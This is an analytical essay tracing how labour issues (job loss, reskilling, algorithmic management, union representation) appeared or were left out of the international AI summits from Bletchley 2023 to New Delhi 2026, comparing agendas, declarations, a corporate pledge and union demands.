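# Labour on the agenda of the international AI summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

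## Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024: from leaving jobs out to naming them

The international AI summits are government-led meetings on how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-chair. Summits in Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) followed, and the next is in Geneva in June 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend alongside AI companies, researchers and some civil society groups.

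The summit series has no treaty or permanent organisation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, described an improvised sequence that relies heavily on each host. The host picks the themes, invites most of the guests and leads work on the outcome text, the declaration or statement that governments endorse at the end. A subject can therefore appear or disappear when the host changes. The outcome texts are non-binding political statements in which governments "affirm" and "resolve". No parliament ratifies them, and no signatory faces a penalty for ignoring them.

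Labour can be on the agenda of such a meeting in three ways. Delegates can treat job loss as a risk of AI, like cyberattacks. They can discuss training people to use the new tools or move to other work. Or they can discuss how to protect workers when software monitors them, sets their pay or dismisses them, and whether unions should take part when governments and companies decide these matters. Training is the easiest to endorse because it places no obligations on employers.

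### What the UK set aside

As host, the UK government explained its choice of subject in an introduction paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The meeting would deal with frontier AI, its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. It would focus on two dangers, misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that do not follow human values and intentions.

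The government put misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation" in a separate paragraph. It wrote that it did not mean to minimise these risks, but that existing international processes and national policymaking were the best places to address them. A glossary defined mass automation as software completing tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than people can.

In the same paper, the government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including economic harms, so its definition did not require leaving jobs out of the summit. The hosts left them out because they wanted to focus on the harms most likely to arise at the frontier and to avoid repeating work under way elsewhere.

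The focus on frontier AI is a weak reason for leaving jobs out. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government issued shortly before the summit, noted that several leading companies were trying to build agents that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. If the companies succeed, mass automation is as much a frontier risk as any other. Yet the paper's two paragraphs on "labour market disruption", listed among the societal harms, relied on studies of exposure to AI as it then stood. Those studies found IT, finance and law most exposed, and education, manufacturing, agriculture and mining least exposed.

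The rest of those two paragraphs is fairly calm. The officials wrote that economists counted displacement among the risks of rapid progress in AI, but that the effects remained uncertain and could be influenced. They added that technology had reduced the need for people in dangerous jobs in the past, and that AI was already cutting paperwork in some roles. About 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940, they wrote, and the economy might return to the pattern before 1980, when new roles roughly made up for those lost to automation. They proposed no measures on any of this, and the paper carried a disclaimer at the top that it was not government policy.

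They had also heard the worry directly. Departments and partner bodies held about two dozen events before the summit, and the UK government's summary of them, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes a concern among the public and in the creative industries that AI, "even safely deployed, could impact jobs and employment prospects". Officials cautioned that a view in the summary might come from a single participant. Even so, the concern exposed a weakness in the scope decision, because a model can pass every test for bioweapons and loss of control and still put an illustrator out of work.

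### What delegates discussed at Bletchley

The UK government's summit programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed eight roundtables for the first day. Four dealt with the risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. None was about work, although the roundtable on society would have been the natural place for it; its brief was elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

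Britain published short summaries from the roundtable chairs, which touch on labour in a few places. The first day's set, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), mentions "economic opportunities" in brackets, as one example of the equality that AI might endanger. The summary of the roundtable on national policy mentions education and skills development as a way to close the digital divide and keep public trust. On the second day Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired a discussion of priorities up to 2028, and its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), includes the sentence "we need to invest in skills". Neither set of summaries mentions job loss or worker protection.

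The summaries are bullet points, so a delegate may well have raised jobs without it appearing in them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, does list the displacement of workers among the risks of AI's spread through society. Since the chair's summary mentions no such risk, this seems to be Frank's own account rather than a report of what delegates said.

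The agreed text contains even less about work. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the word "employment" once, between housing and transport, in a list of areas of daily life where AI is already in use. Three sentences later, the 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged significant risks "in those domains of daily life", which is the closest they came to calling AI a risk to jobs. Their list of issues needing attention included human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and several others, but not work.

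### The open letter and the co-pilot

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a missed opportunity in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists signed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The main American and European union federations also signed, as did the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members in 167 countries and territories.

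The signatories described a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote existential risks from systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. They pointed instead to harms that people were already suffering: being fired by algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and artists and small firms being driven out of business. They asked for the communities most exposed to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

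The letter's complaint about work concerned algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, and the signatories wanted representation as the remedy. The letter did not mention mass unemployment. The government had set aside mass automation, and its introduction paper did not list algorithmic management, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. The signatories were measured about attendance, calling the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", while Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had been "denied proper representation". Only around 100 people could attend, and many of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library instead, as Frank noted.

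On jobs, Sunak said people should think of AI as a "co-pilot". He had used the phrase on 26 October, in a speech on AI and again when asked about jobs. McGrath (2023), in *Sunak*, a report for the Independent, writes that he cited welfare caseworkers who already used AI and conceded that there would be "changes in the labour market". He repeated the idea at the summit's closing press conference. According to the BBC's *AI summit*, he acknowledged people's anxiety but told them not to worry, because the government was building a world-class education system. He pointed to a new qualification for school leavers in England, with some English and maths up to the age of 18, and to plans for technical training and adult education.

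This answered a question about job loss with domestic training, which offered little to a worker just dismissed by software. That same evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) remarked that Sunak did not challenge Musk's claim that work would become optional.

The fullest reply came the next day in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023), from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body. The institute accepted that AI could make the country more productive, but argued that the co-pilot picture mostly fits people who already have good pay and control over their work, because employers design tools to serve them. For others, it argued, the software takes control of the work. At a conference the institute held on the summit's fringe, a voice artist described losing work to models trained on recordings from casting sessions, without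 consent or proper payment. A representative of the Communication Workers Union described postal workers facing more deliveries per shift for no more money. These accounts do not show how common such cases are, but they do show that a job can get worse when it becomes "faster, quicker", the words Sunak used to praise AI.

### The case for a narrow agenda

Defenders of the UK's choice had serious arguments, the simplest of which was about time. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, set them out to MPs the following week in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with ten to a hundred times that investment behind them, and neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what those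 models would be able to do. Sunak (2023) had also argued, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to act together without one. A two-day summit of 100 people could not cover everything.

A short agenda also seems to have produced results. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged that the summit had met its aims, "albeit narrow ones". Governments and developers agreed on the testing of new models, Britain announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, and delegates secured further summits and commissioned a scientific assessment of the state of AI, later the International AI Safety Report. Gill thought this would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. Velasco and colleagues argue more generally that a clear scope avoids duplication, attracts participants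 and makes progress easier. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where clear limits helped. They fear that with a wide agenda, arguments over social policy will crowd out cooperation on the most advanced systems. Google DeepMind staff were among the many people who wrote the memo, and it recommends a place for leading AI companies in the core group, which is close to what the open letter had objected to. These are reasons to read the memo with some care, but they don't refute its argument.

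The argument from duplication is weaker. Clifford could fairly say that AI was already on the agenda of the G7, the OECD, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative launched by France and Canada. But Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Leaving automation to those three bodies excluded these countries from the discussion. The obvious alternative was the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards, but the introduction paper did not name it.

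China was another factor. Sunak held that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, and Clifford told MPs that the negotiators had kept the Declaration fairly general to find common ground. Extreme risks were a promising place to find it. In a ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, he recalled being surprised, on a visit to China, by how closely the risks people there wanted to discuss matched the lists circulating in Western AI safety circles. Clifford did not press the point, but China and Saudi Arabia do not permit independent trade unions, and a paragraph on the right to organise might have kept them from signing. This could explain why the Declaration leaves out workers' rights, but not why it leaves out job loss and retraining, which threaten no government's control over unions.

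One valuable result of Bletchley, the agreement on testing models before release, did not need China's consent. It came from a separate session, without China, for what Clifford called "like-mindeds". Asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford said the breadth of "safety" was one of the matters still open. He thought it "completely legitimate" to say that the benefits and harms of AI go far beyond catastrophe.

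On balance, brevity is a good defence for leaving jobs out of the programme, but a much weaker one for leaving them out of the Declaration. Governments found room there for housing, food security and biodiversity, and one sentence on jobs would not have prevented agreement.

### Seoul: work enters through innovation

Six months later, South Korea kept Bletchley's focus on safety and added innovation and inclusivity as priorities for the Seoul summit. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo called the three closely interconnected, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Advanced AI remained the core subject, but governments now also wanted to discuss its benefits and who would receive them.

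Labour entered the agenda first as a risk. The programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), listed two sessions for ministers on 22 May. The first was about AI safety. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", invited them to explore responses to social and economic harms that AI makes worse, such as energy and environmental threats, "labor market impacts", misinformation and bias. Britain, which had assigned mass automation to other forums in October 2023, was now co-chairing a summit that put the labour market before ministers from around the world.

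The agreed text treated work differently from the summit programme. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed, appears with the leaders' texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its passages on work fall under the heading of innovation and do not mention job loss. In paragraph 2.1, ministers list workforce development with investment and research as priorities for governments seeking to promote AI innovation. In paragraph 2.2, they express an intention to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to raise productivity and "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". This is the statement's only hint of worker protection. It is a condition on the spread of AI, but the statement does not specify which rights should be protected, who should protect them, or how.

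Paragraph 2.4 has one sentence on training, between the energy use of AI and low-power chips. Ministers welcomed "collaborative efforts to explore measures" for upskilling and reskilling the workforce. Their stated aim was for people to become "confident users and developers of AI" and so raise innovation and productivity. It is not clear that they had in mind workers whose jobs had disappeared. Paragraph 3.1 mentions stronger social safety nets, but only as something AI might help to bring about, and does not refer to people who lose work because of it.

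On the labour market, ministers only welcomed efforts to explore measures, which is about as little as a government can do in a diplomatic text. They set no date or task. Elsewhere in the statement, they were "committed" to easier access to AI resources for small firms and universities. On severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, they set out to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in France.

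The leaders said less about labour than their ministers did. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its nine paragraphs cover safety institutes, human rights, the digital divide, gender diversity and the environment, but do not mention jobs, skills or workers. They also omit the Bletchley text's passing reference to "employment". A statement of intent annexed to the Declaration deals only with the science of AI safety.

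The companies' promises, made on the same day, were also about dangerous capabilities. Sixteen firms signed the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI among the signatories. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said the companies' task was to set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model. A firm could keep such a promise even if its customers cut half their staff. At a side event, the Global AI Forum, 14 companies including Samsung, Google and Microsoft made a softer pledge to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit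 equally from AI. That pledge was closer to economic fairness, but it was still not about terms of employment.

China attended in person but signed neither the leaders' nor the ministers' text. This is weak evidence that a wider agenda discourages countries from signing, because the Declaration came from a small group of mostly allied leaders who wrote of protecting "democratic values", and China later signed the 2025 Paris text, which came from a summit with an even broader agenda.

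The hosts named no unions. The programme describes the guests at the ministers' session, apart from governments and the UN, as key figures from industry, academia and civil society. The UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, uses much the same categories. A union official may have attended as part of civil society, but neither document shows whether one did. The leaders' Declaration calls for collaboration among governments, the private sector, academia and civil society, a list with a separate category for employers but none for workers. None of the texts that governments agreed in Seoul mentions social dialogue, the negotiation between employers, workers' representatives and often governments through which many countries settle changes at work.

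## Paris 2025: the future of work becomes a summit theme

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It named the event the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been a "safety" summit. More than 1,000 people took part, ten times as many as at Bletchley, and they came from over 100 countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, written by Laura Caroli for CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. Caroli thinks President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract money to the French AI industry. He announced €109 billion of investment in the industry that week.

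The French government gave its own reasons in the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Macron wrote that AI was a matter of sovereignty, and that governments needed to anticipate its demand for energy and its challenges for "the world of work and creativity". Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for the summit, wanted to move the discussion "from science fiction to reality". The organisers also complained that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. A broad agenda suited the longer guest list, because every government has a labour market, while those with no leading AI company have little to contribute on testing frontier models.

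The organisers divided the preparations into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Sana de Courcelles, the envoy for the future of work, led a group of almost 40 representatives of governments, unions, employers, companies and universities. The group's stated aim was to promote socially responsible use of AI "through sustained social dialogue". It was mainly expected to produce a network of observatories to track how AI affects work and a set of commitments from employers, neither of which required any government to pass a law.

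Work was an official theme but not a leading one. According to the press kit's figures, the group on work was the smallest of the five, while the one on public interest AI had more than 200 people. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed wider access to AI, a smaller environmental footprint and better global governance as the meeting's three major objectives, and did not include work.

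### What governments signed

Governments affirmed six priorities in the summit's outcome text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The fourth was "encouraging AI deployment that positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". Leaders at Bletchley and Seoul had set no priority on work. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the English version of the statement with the list of endorsers.

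In one further sentence on the subject, governments recognised a need for more shared knowledge of AI's effects on the job market, to come from the network of observatories. They hoped to foresee how AI would change education, training and the workplace, and to use AI to raise productivity and skills and to foster "quality and working conditions and social dialogue". The English is awkward, but the French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), makes it plainer that AI is the tool and better social dialogue is one of the things governments hope to achieve with it. Unions usually ask instead for a dialogue about AI in which workers can influence how their employer uses it, but the Paris wording does not require any consultation.

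The Paris text was still the first from a summit to mention social dialogue. Governments did not mention job losses, the right to organise or algorithmic management. They acknowledged work on AI by the UN General Assembly, UNESCO, the OECD, the African Union, the G7 and several other bodies, but left out the ILO, which was about to help run the observatories.

Negotiators seem to have settled the labour wording early. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, has the same two passages on work as the final version, including a typing error ("though" for "through"). A sentence on global governance changed after that draft.

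The official list has 60 endorsers: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China is among them, so the mention of social dialogue evidently did not stop it from endorsing.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The US gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Caroli reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Neither account mentions labour. The British were taking part in the work track. The day before the refusal, one of their officials addressed the Labour Ministry's conference and presented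 a slide showing the UK alongside the Network of AI Observatories on Work.

### A day at the Labour Ministry

That conference gave the subject a full day, at the ministry rather than the Grand Palais. The programme, the French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), had sessions on productivity and skills, working conditions and health, algorithmic management and recruitment, and gender equality. Algorithmic management, the main workplace complaint in the open letter of 2023, was discussed for more than an hour. Stefano Scarpetta of the OECD presented a survey of employers on the topic. The recruitment company Adecco and France Travail, the public employment service, then spoke about AI in hiring. The programme listed no union speaker for that session.

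Unions spoke in the afternoon. Eric Manzi of the ITUC sat on a panel with the French labour minister and the heads of the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers. Later, the European Trade Union Confederation, five French union confederations and four employers' bodies took part in an exchange between "social partners", the European term for unions and employers' associations. The schedule allowed 80 minutes for 14 speakers, or under six minutes each. This was still a large change from Seoul, where the hosts had named no unions.

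There were fewer of them on the main summit programme. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, a federation that represents more than 20 million workers in 150 countries, joined a panel called "Harnessing AI for the Future of Work". The other panellists were the chief executives of Airbus and Adecco and the head of the ILO, and de Courcelles moderated. UNI Europa, the federation's European arm, described Hoffman as one of the few people at the summit who spoke directly for workers.

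At the ministry's morning session, Sarah Darrall of the British technology department presented an international survey of workers. According to the slides (French Ministry of Labour, *Conférence internationale*, 2025), the survey covered 1,000 employees in each of 12 countries (Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Slovakia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US) and 500 in Kenya. The polling company Deltapoll did the fieldwork between 18 December 2024 and 6 January 2025. A slide headed "Workers are optimistic about the impact of AI" showed that 72% of respondents thought AI was likely to improve their experience at work, 24% thought it unlikely and 4% did not know.

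That heading is too broad, because the 72% comes from about 8,500 people who already used AI to assist with their work or expected to within a year, out of a full sample of 12,500. If nobody in the remaining third shared their optimism, the figure for all workers would be about half, so the true figure probably lies between half and 72%. The group could also easily have excluded warehouse workers whose pace is set by software, since they do not use AI "to assist" with their jobs. The question was about people's experience at work, not whether they expected to keep their jobs.

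The observatory network is officially called the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, describes it as a voluntary platform, run by the ILO and the OECD, for publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profits. Its members are to share evidence, align their methods so that countries can compare results, and promote fair access to the opportunities AI creates. Germany already had such an observatory, and France had LaborIA, a research laboratory that its Labour Ministry set up in 2021 with the computing institute Inria.

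Kumar, who works at Inria, thinks the network relies mostly on statistics and policy analysis and could miss what happens inside workplaces. She coordinates a group of five research labs that has joined the network to supply case studies, with attention to employees who are not managers. One of the labs, the Institute for the Future of Work, had criticised Sunak's "co-pilot" in 2023. Kumar has an obvious interest in the argument, but it is fair, because a table of employment by occupation will not show that a job has become faster and more closely watched.

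### The companies' pledge

Employers promised more than governments did. In the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), companies committed to six objectives. They promised to promote social dialogue with workers' representatives over the adoption, deployment and assessment of AI, "including through collective bargaining", and to invest in training together with unions. They also promised to protect workers' health and safety, including mental health, as well as their autonomy and dignity, and to prevent discrimination in hiring. They would respect workers' privacy and protect them from the risks of algorithmic management, such as the misuse of digital surveillance.

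The sixth objective, on productivity and inclusiveness, contains the most specific promise. Signatories would require their AI suppliers to respect global labour standards, including living wages and safe workplaces, for the people who prepare data for AI systems. To keep this promise, a bank that buys a chatbot would have to find out who labelled the training data and what they earned. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, spoke for these workers in Paris. She came with African Tech Workers Rising, a project that UNI supports.

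Most of the other promises are weaker. A company can "promote" dialogue and still install the software regardless of what it hears. The signatories promised to "ensure AI eliminates biases in recruitment", which no employer can guarantee. They made no promise about dismissals, and they referred to sharing the benefits of AI broadly without setting a share for workers.

The companies were left to enforce their commitments themselves. Each would develop a framework to measure its own progress. An international working group would propose a limited list of indicators by September 2025, and the companies could then present their first self-assessments as a collective result at the 2026 G7 summit in France. There was no outside inspector, no penalty and no procedure for expelling a company that failed to keep its commitments.

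The signatories are also hard to identify, which makes it harder for employees to hold an employer to the pledge. UNI put the number at more than 70 employers in *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining, training and supply* (2025). The French Ministry of Labour's English text and its French text, *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance dans le monde* (2025), both end with a heading for the list of first signatories, followed by a bracketed note where the logos should be. A few names appeared elsewhere. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announced that the firm had signed alongside 29 member companies of Impact AI, a French business association.

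Hoffman welcomed the pledge and praised the first signatories, but called it "not a replacement for regulation, but a complement" to public policy. That seems right, since a union already in negotiations could cite the pledge, but a worker without a union could do very little with it.

### What the unions asked for

Two speakers on the panel at the Grand Palais differed over how worried people should be. Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general of the ILO, expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. "We're not too much worried" about massive job loss, he said, according to Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025), although he accepted that millions of jobs would be lost. He was concerned that AI could widen the gender pay gap, because it was mostly taking over clerical work, which women do more often than men. He was also concerned that the new jobs might pay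 less and offer less protection, as in the gig economy. The ILO reported that he also called for more public and private investment in training, and for social dialogue.

Hoffman emphasised the people who would lose out. She argued that even modest projections had many millions of people displaced within five years, and that "we can't sweep those people under the rug". Her forecast is compatible with Houngbo's, since a net gain in jobs does not help a 55-year-old payroll clerk if the new ones are in another city and require a different education. But Houngbo's account suggests focusing on training and the quality of new jobs, while Hoffman's suggests bargaining before employers introduce the systems.

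The ITUC made the most precise demands, set out in Scoop's *AI Action Summit*. It wanted workers and their unions to help decide how AI enters the workplace. It also wanted a guarantee that nobody would use AI to undermine the right to organise, and human oversight wherever algorithms affected employment, pay or conditions. Manzi also called for stronger national and international regulation, and the ITUC specifically wanted a binding ILO convention on work through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps.

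The companies that signed the pledge met part of the unions' first demand. On the right to organise, they promised to respect freedom of association when collecting workers' data. Neither the companies nor the governments promised human oversight of decisions about pay or dismissal. Governments offered no new regulation and did not endorse the convention. Unions could still pursue the convention through the ILO, which had already scheduled talks on standards for platform work at its 2025 and 2026 conferences, according to eTrade for all's *ILO launches new AI and Digital Economy online knowledge hub*.

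Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a critical US research group, attended as delegates and objected to the whole approach. They wrote that the productivity gains promised in the mainstream agenda depended on devaluing and displacing workers, who were then mostly offered "reskilling and adaptation". They wanted workers to have a share of the gains and co-determination, meaning a decisive say over whether an employer uses a system at all. Their criticism is accurate about the Statement but a little harsh on the pledge, which puts collective bargaining first.

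### Two meanings of "pro-worker"

JD Vance, the US vice president, also claimed to be on the workers' side. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the leaders' session on 11 February that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the Trump administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path for AI", so that the technology would create jobs in the United States. He argued that AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings", and said that AI executives who spoke of replacing workers had missed the point.

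The reasoning is that rules slow investment and investment creates jobs, so light rules are good for workers. This is partly right, since a country that drives away a growing industry also loses its jobs. But growth does not determine who gets the gains or whether software may dismiss a worker. "Never" is also a strong word, given that the head of the ILO, himself an optimist, had predicted the loss of millions of jobs the day before.

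In January 2025 the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other civil society groups, adopted an opinion called "Pro-worker AI", using the same adjective as Vance for nearly the opposite policy. It presented the opinion at a side event in Paris on 10 February. The opinion called for more involvement of workers when employers introduce AI, and for rules to fill gaps in workers' protection. A member of the employers' group presented a counter-opinion, which held that the EU already had the legal framework it needed. Vance went further than the counter-opinion and attacked parts of existing EU law, including the rules on data protection and online content.

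### Did breadth crowd out safety?

Supporters of a narrow agenda complained about the Paris summit. In Seoul, ministers had set out to develop proposals for thresholds of severe risk in time for the French summit, but the Paris Statement contains no thresholds. In it, governments "note" the companies' voluntary safety commitments and promise further work on information integrity and transparency. Caroli wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is slightly too strong, since the word still appears, but she is right about the substance. She reported that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, but that none presented its framework at the event, where they showed new products instead. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the statement.

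The organisers wrote in the press kit that "no subject will be avoided". The track on trust in AI had brought together more than 20 states and some 50 civil society organisations to discuss risks, including malicious use, but it led to no new commitment on severe risks in the Statement. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a shift away from "unrealistic risks" towards practical policy. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the summit had permanently put the sustainability of AI itself on the international agenda, which a meeting confined to frontier risks would probably not have done.

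Safety lost ground in Paris, but a statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that the attention did not shift to labour. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and people often quote him as a critic of its neglect of safety. He named three neglected subjects: the need for democracies to lead in AI, the security risks, and the economic transition. On the third, he wrote that advanced AI could bring "the largest change to the global labor market in human history". If attention had moved from safety to the work track, he should have found labour well covered. He thought both safety and labour deserved a place at the top of the next agenda.

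Amodei's company sells AI and has reason to describe its effects as enormous. He was also thinking of a different labour problem from the one in the Paris documents. Houngbo reasoned from current employment trends, while Amodei reasoned from systems he expected by 2030 at the latest, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Amodei asked governments to measure AI's economic effects, as the observatories were meant to do, although he did not mention them. He also asked for eventual policies to ensure that everyone shares in the gains, but not for social dialogue. Governments in Paris had agreed nothing on sharing the gains.

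Investment was a more likely rival to safety than labour was. Macron's €109 billion, the product launches and Vance's speech were all part of a contest to build AI fastest, and Kak and Myers West blamed that contest for pushing out the public interest, including the interests of workers. Labour had two short passages in the Statement, which seems too little to have displaced other topics.

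## Delhi 2026: work treated as a matter of skills and development

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first hosted by a developing country and was much larger than the earlier ones. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000. It describes the hosts as less interested in who was building the most capable model than in how to get AI to people whom earlier technology had served badly.

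The organisers grouped the agenda under three themes, or sutras: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or chakras, covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good. Labour issues fell mainly to the group on human capital, the economist's term for the skills and knowledge that make people productive. France had called its track "the future of work", which was broad enough to include pay, hours and dismissal. The Indian title refers to what workers know, and the group's best-known products were about training.

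### The development case

The organisers acknowledged that AI would disrupt work. IndiaAI, the government programme behind the summit, wrote in its background note that AI was "fundamentally reshaping" employment around the world. *About the Summit*, an unofficial copy of the summit's website, says that AI separates people who can adapt to new ways of working from people who cannot, and that the problem is worst in developing economies, which lack the institutions to retrain workers. It adds that countries have so far acted separately, with too little money and no globally recognised training programmes, and that entire communities could fall behind. The government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, accordingly gave the working group the task of shaping "an equitable AI skilling ecosystem" that would allow "smooth workforce transitions".

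India also had a national interest in the subject, as described in the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Its chief executive, BVR Subrahmanyam, wrote that India had more than 9 million technology and customer service professionals and the world's largest pool of young digital talent. He argued that choices made now would determine whether the technology sector lost jobs by 2031 or created new ones. He supported a national "AI Talent Mission" to teach AI throughout the education system, retrain people on a massive scale and attract experts from abroad.

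The focus on skills and development makes some sense. Much of India's software and call-centre work serves foreign clients, and no Indian law on dismissals can stop a bank in London from replacing its Indian contractor with a chatbot. Better skills might keep some of that work in the country. Many other Indians work informally, without a contract or social insurance. The organisers could also argue that a farmer with no employer gains more from a cheap crop-advice tool in her own language than from a right to be consulted at work.

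But programmers and call-centre staff, the workers NITI Aayog was most worried about, do have employers. They can need both training and protection. For example, a call-centre worker who takes a course in AI may still want to know whether software is scoring her calls.

Indian officials were mostly reassuring during the week. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, told people not to expect a massive negative impact on jobs and predicted that AI would create many more roles, according to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*. But V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, said the direction AI took in India would depend on deliberate national choices, according to ThePrint's *It’s skill or sink, say panellists at AI Impact Summit* (2026). Krishnan had also attended the launch of a UNESCO assessment of India that warned of disruption to jobs and proposed a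 national platform to help workers through it, according to Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform*.

### Two sentences in the Declaration

The outcome text, the New Delhi Declaration, has a two-sentence section on human capital. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments wrote that realising the full promise of AI requires "equipping individuals with relevant skills" through education, AI workforce development, training for public officials, public awareness, AI literacy and better vocational training. They also encouraged international collaboration on skilling and reskilling, and took note of a set of voluntary guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development.

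"Workforce" appears twice in the Declaration, both times in the phrase "AI workforce development". The words "worker", "job", "labour", "union", "social dialogue", "rights" and "employment" do not appear. In Paris a year earlier, governments had at least named labour markets and social dialogue. In Delhi they did not say who should equip individuals with skills or who should pay for it, and the Declaration's section on skills gives employers no task.

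*Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in Organiser, a weekly sympathetic to India's ruling party, gives the two documents fuller titles. It calls the principles the Voluntary Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI, and refers to what appears to be the same playbook as the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook. It presents both as practical help for governments. Because the principles are voluntary, a government that endorses them takes on no duty to fund training, and an employer that ignores them faces no penalty.

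The principles also had less support than the Declaration suggests. Twenty-four countries and international organisations endorsed them, about a quarter of the number that signed the Declaration. The others only "took note", which in UN practice means neither approval nor disapproval. This is hard to reconcile with Organiser's claim that the summit put labour transitions "at the heart of conversations on AI". Singh and colleagues argue more cautiously that a place in the summit's formal structure gave workforce transition an institutional weight it had lacked before, but this overlooks the Paris summit, where work already had an official track.

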